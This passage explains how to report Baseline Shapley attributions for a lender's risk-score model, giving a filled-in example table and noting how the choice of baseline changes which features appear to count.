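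Günther and colleagues also argue that such cards could help providers comply with the European Union's AI Act. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output. This requirement applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027. It is unclear whether regulators will accept the cards for this purpose, and Günther and colleagues did not test whether doctors or loan applicants understand them.

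For Baseline Shapley, the essential parts of both proposals fit into a short table. It should also include the results for a second reasonable baseline, which the checklist doesn't require. Here is how a lender might fill it in for the loan example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output and scale | Risk score in points; higher means riskier |
| Explained input | Debt 3, late payments 4, region code 7; score 18 |
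| Baseline | Debt 1, late payments 1, region code 2; score 3 |
| Reason for the baseline | An approved applicant with a low score |
| Feature groups | None; each field switches separately |
| Absent features | Take their values from the baseline |
| Estimator and error | All eight hybrid inputs; no sampling error |
| Attributions | Debt 9, late payments 6, region code 0; total 15 |
| Second baseline | Debt 3, late payments 1, region code 2; score 9 |
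| Attributions with the second baseline | Debt 0, late payments 9, region code 0; total 9 |
| Effect of single changes | One unit less debt: score 12; one fewer late payment: score 15 |

If the lender averages over a background set, it should describe the group, state the number of rows and report how much the attributions vary between rows. If it samples coalitions or feature orders, the error entry should give the standard error or the spread between repeated runs, along with the number of model evaluations and the random seed.

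The second baseline should be one that the lender could equally well have chosen for the same purpose, because a deliberately extreme one would almost always change the result. Here, late payments count against the applicant with both baselines, while debt goes from the largest attribution to none. The lender can name late payments as a reason without much qualification, but any statement about debt has to mention the comparison. For example, it would be accurate to say "Debt accounts for 9 of the 15 points between your score and that of an approved applicant who owes less", but not "Your debt adds 9 points to your risk", which leaves out the comparison.
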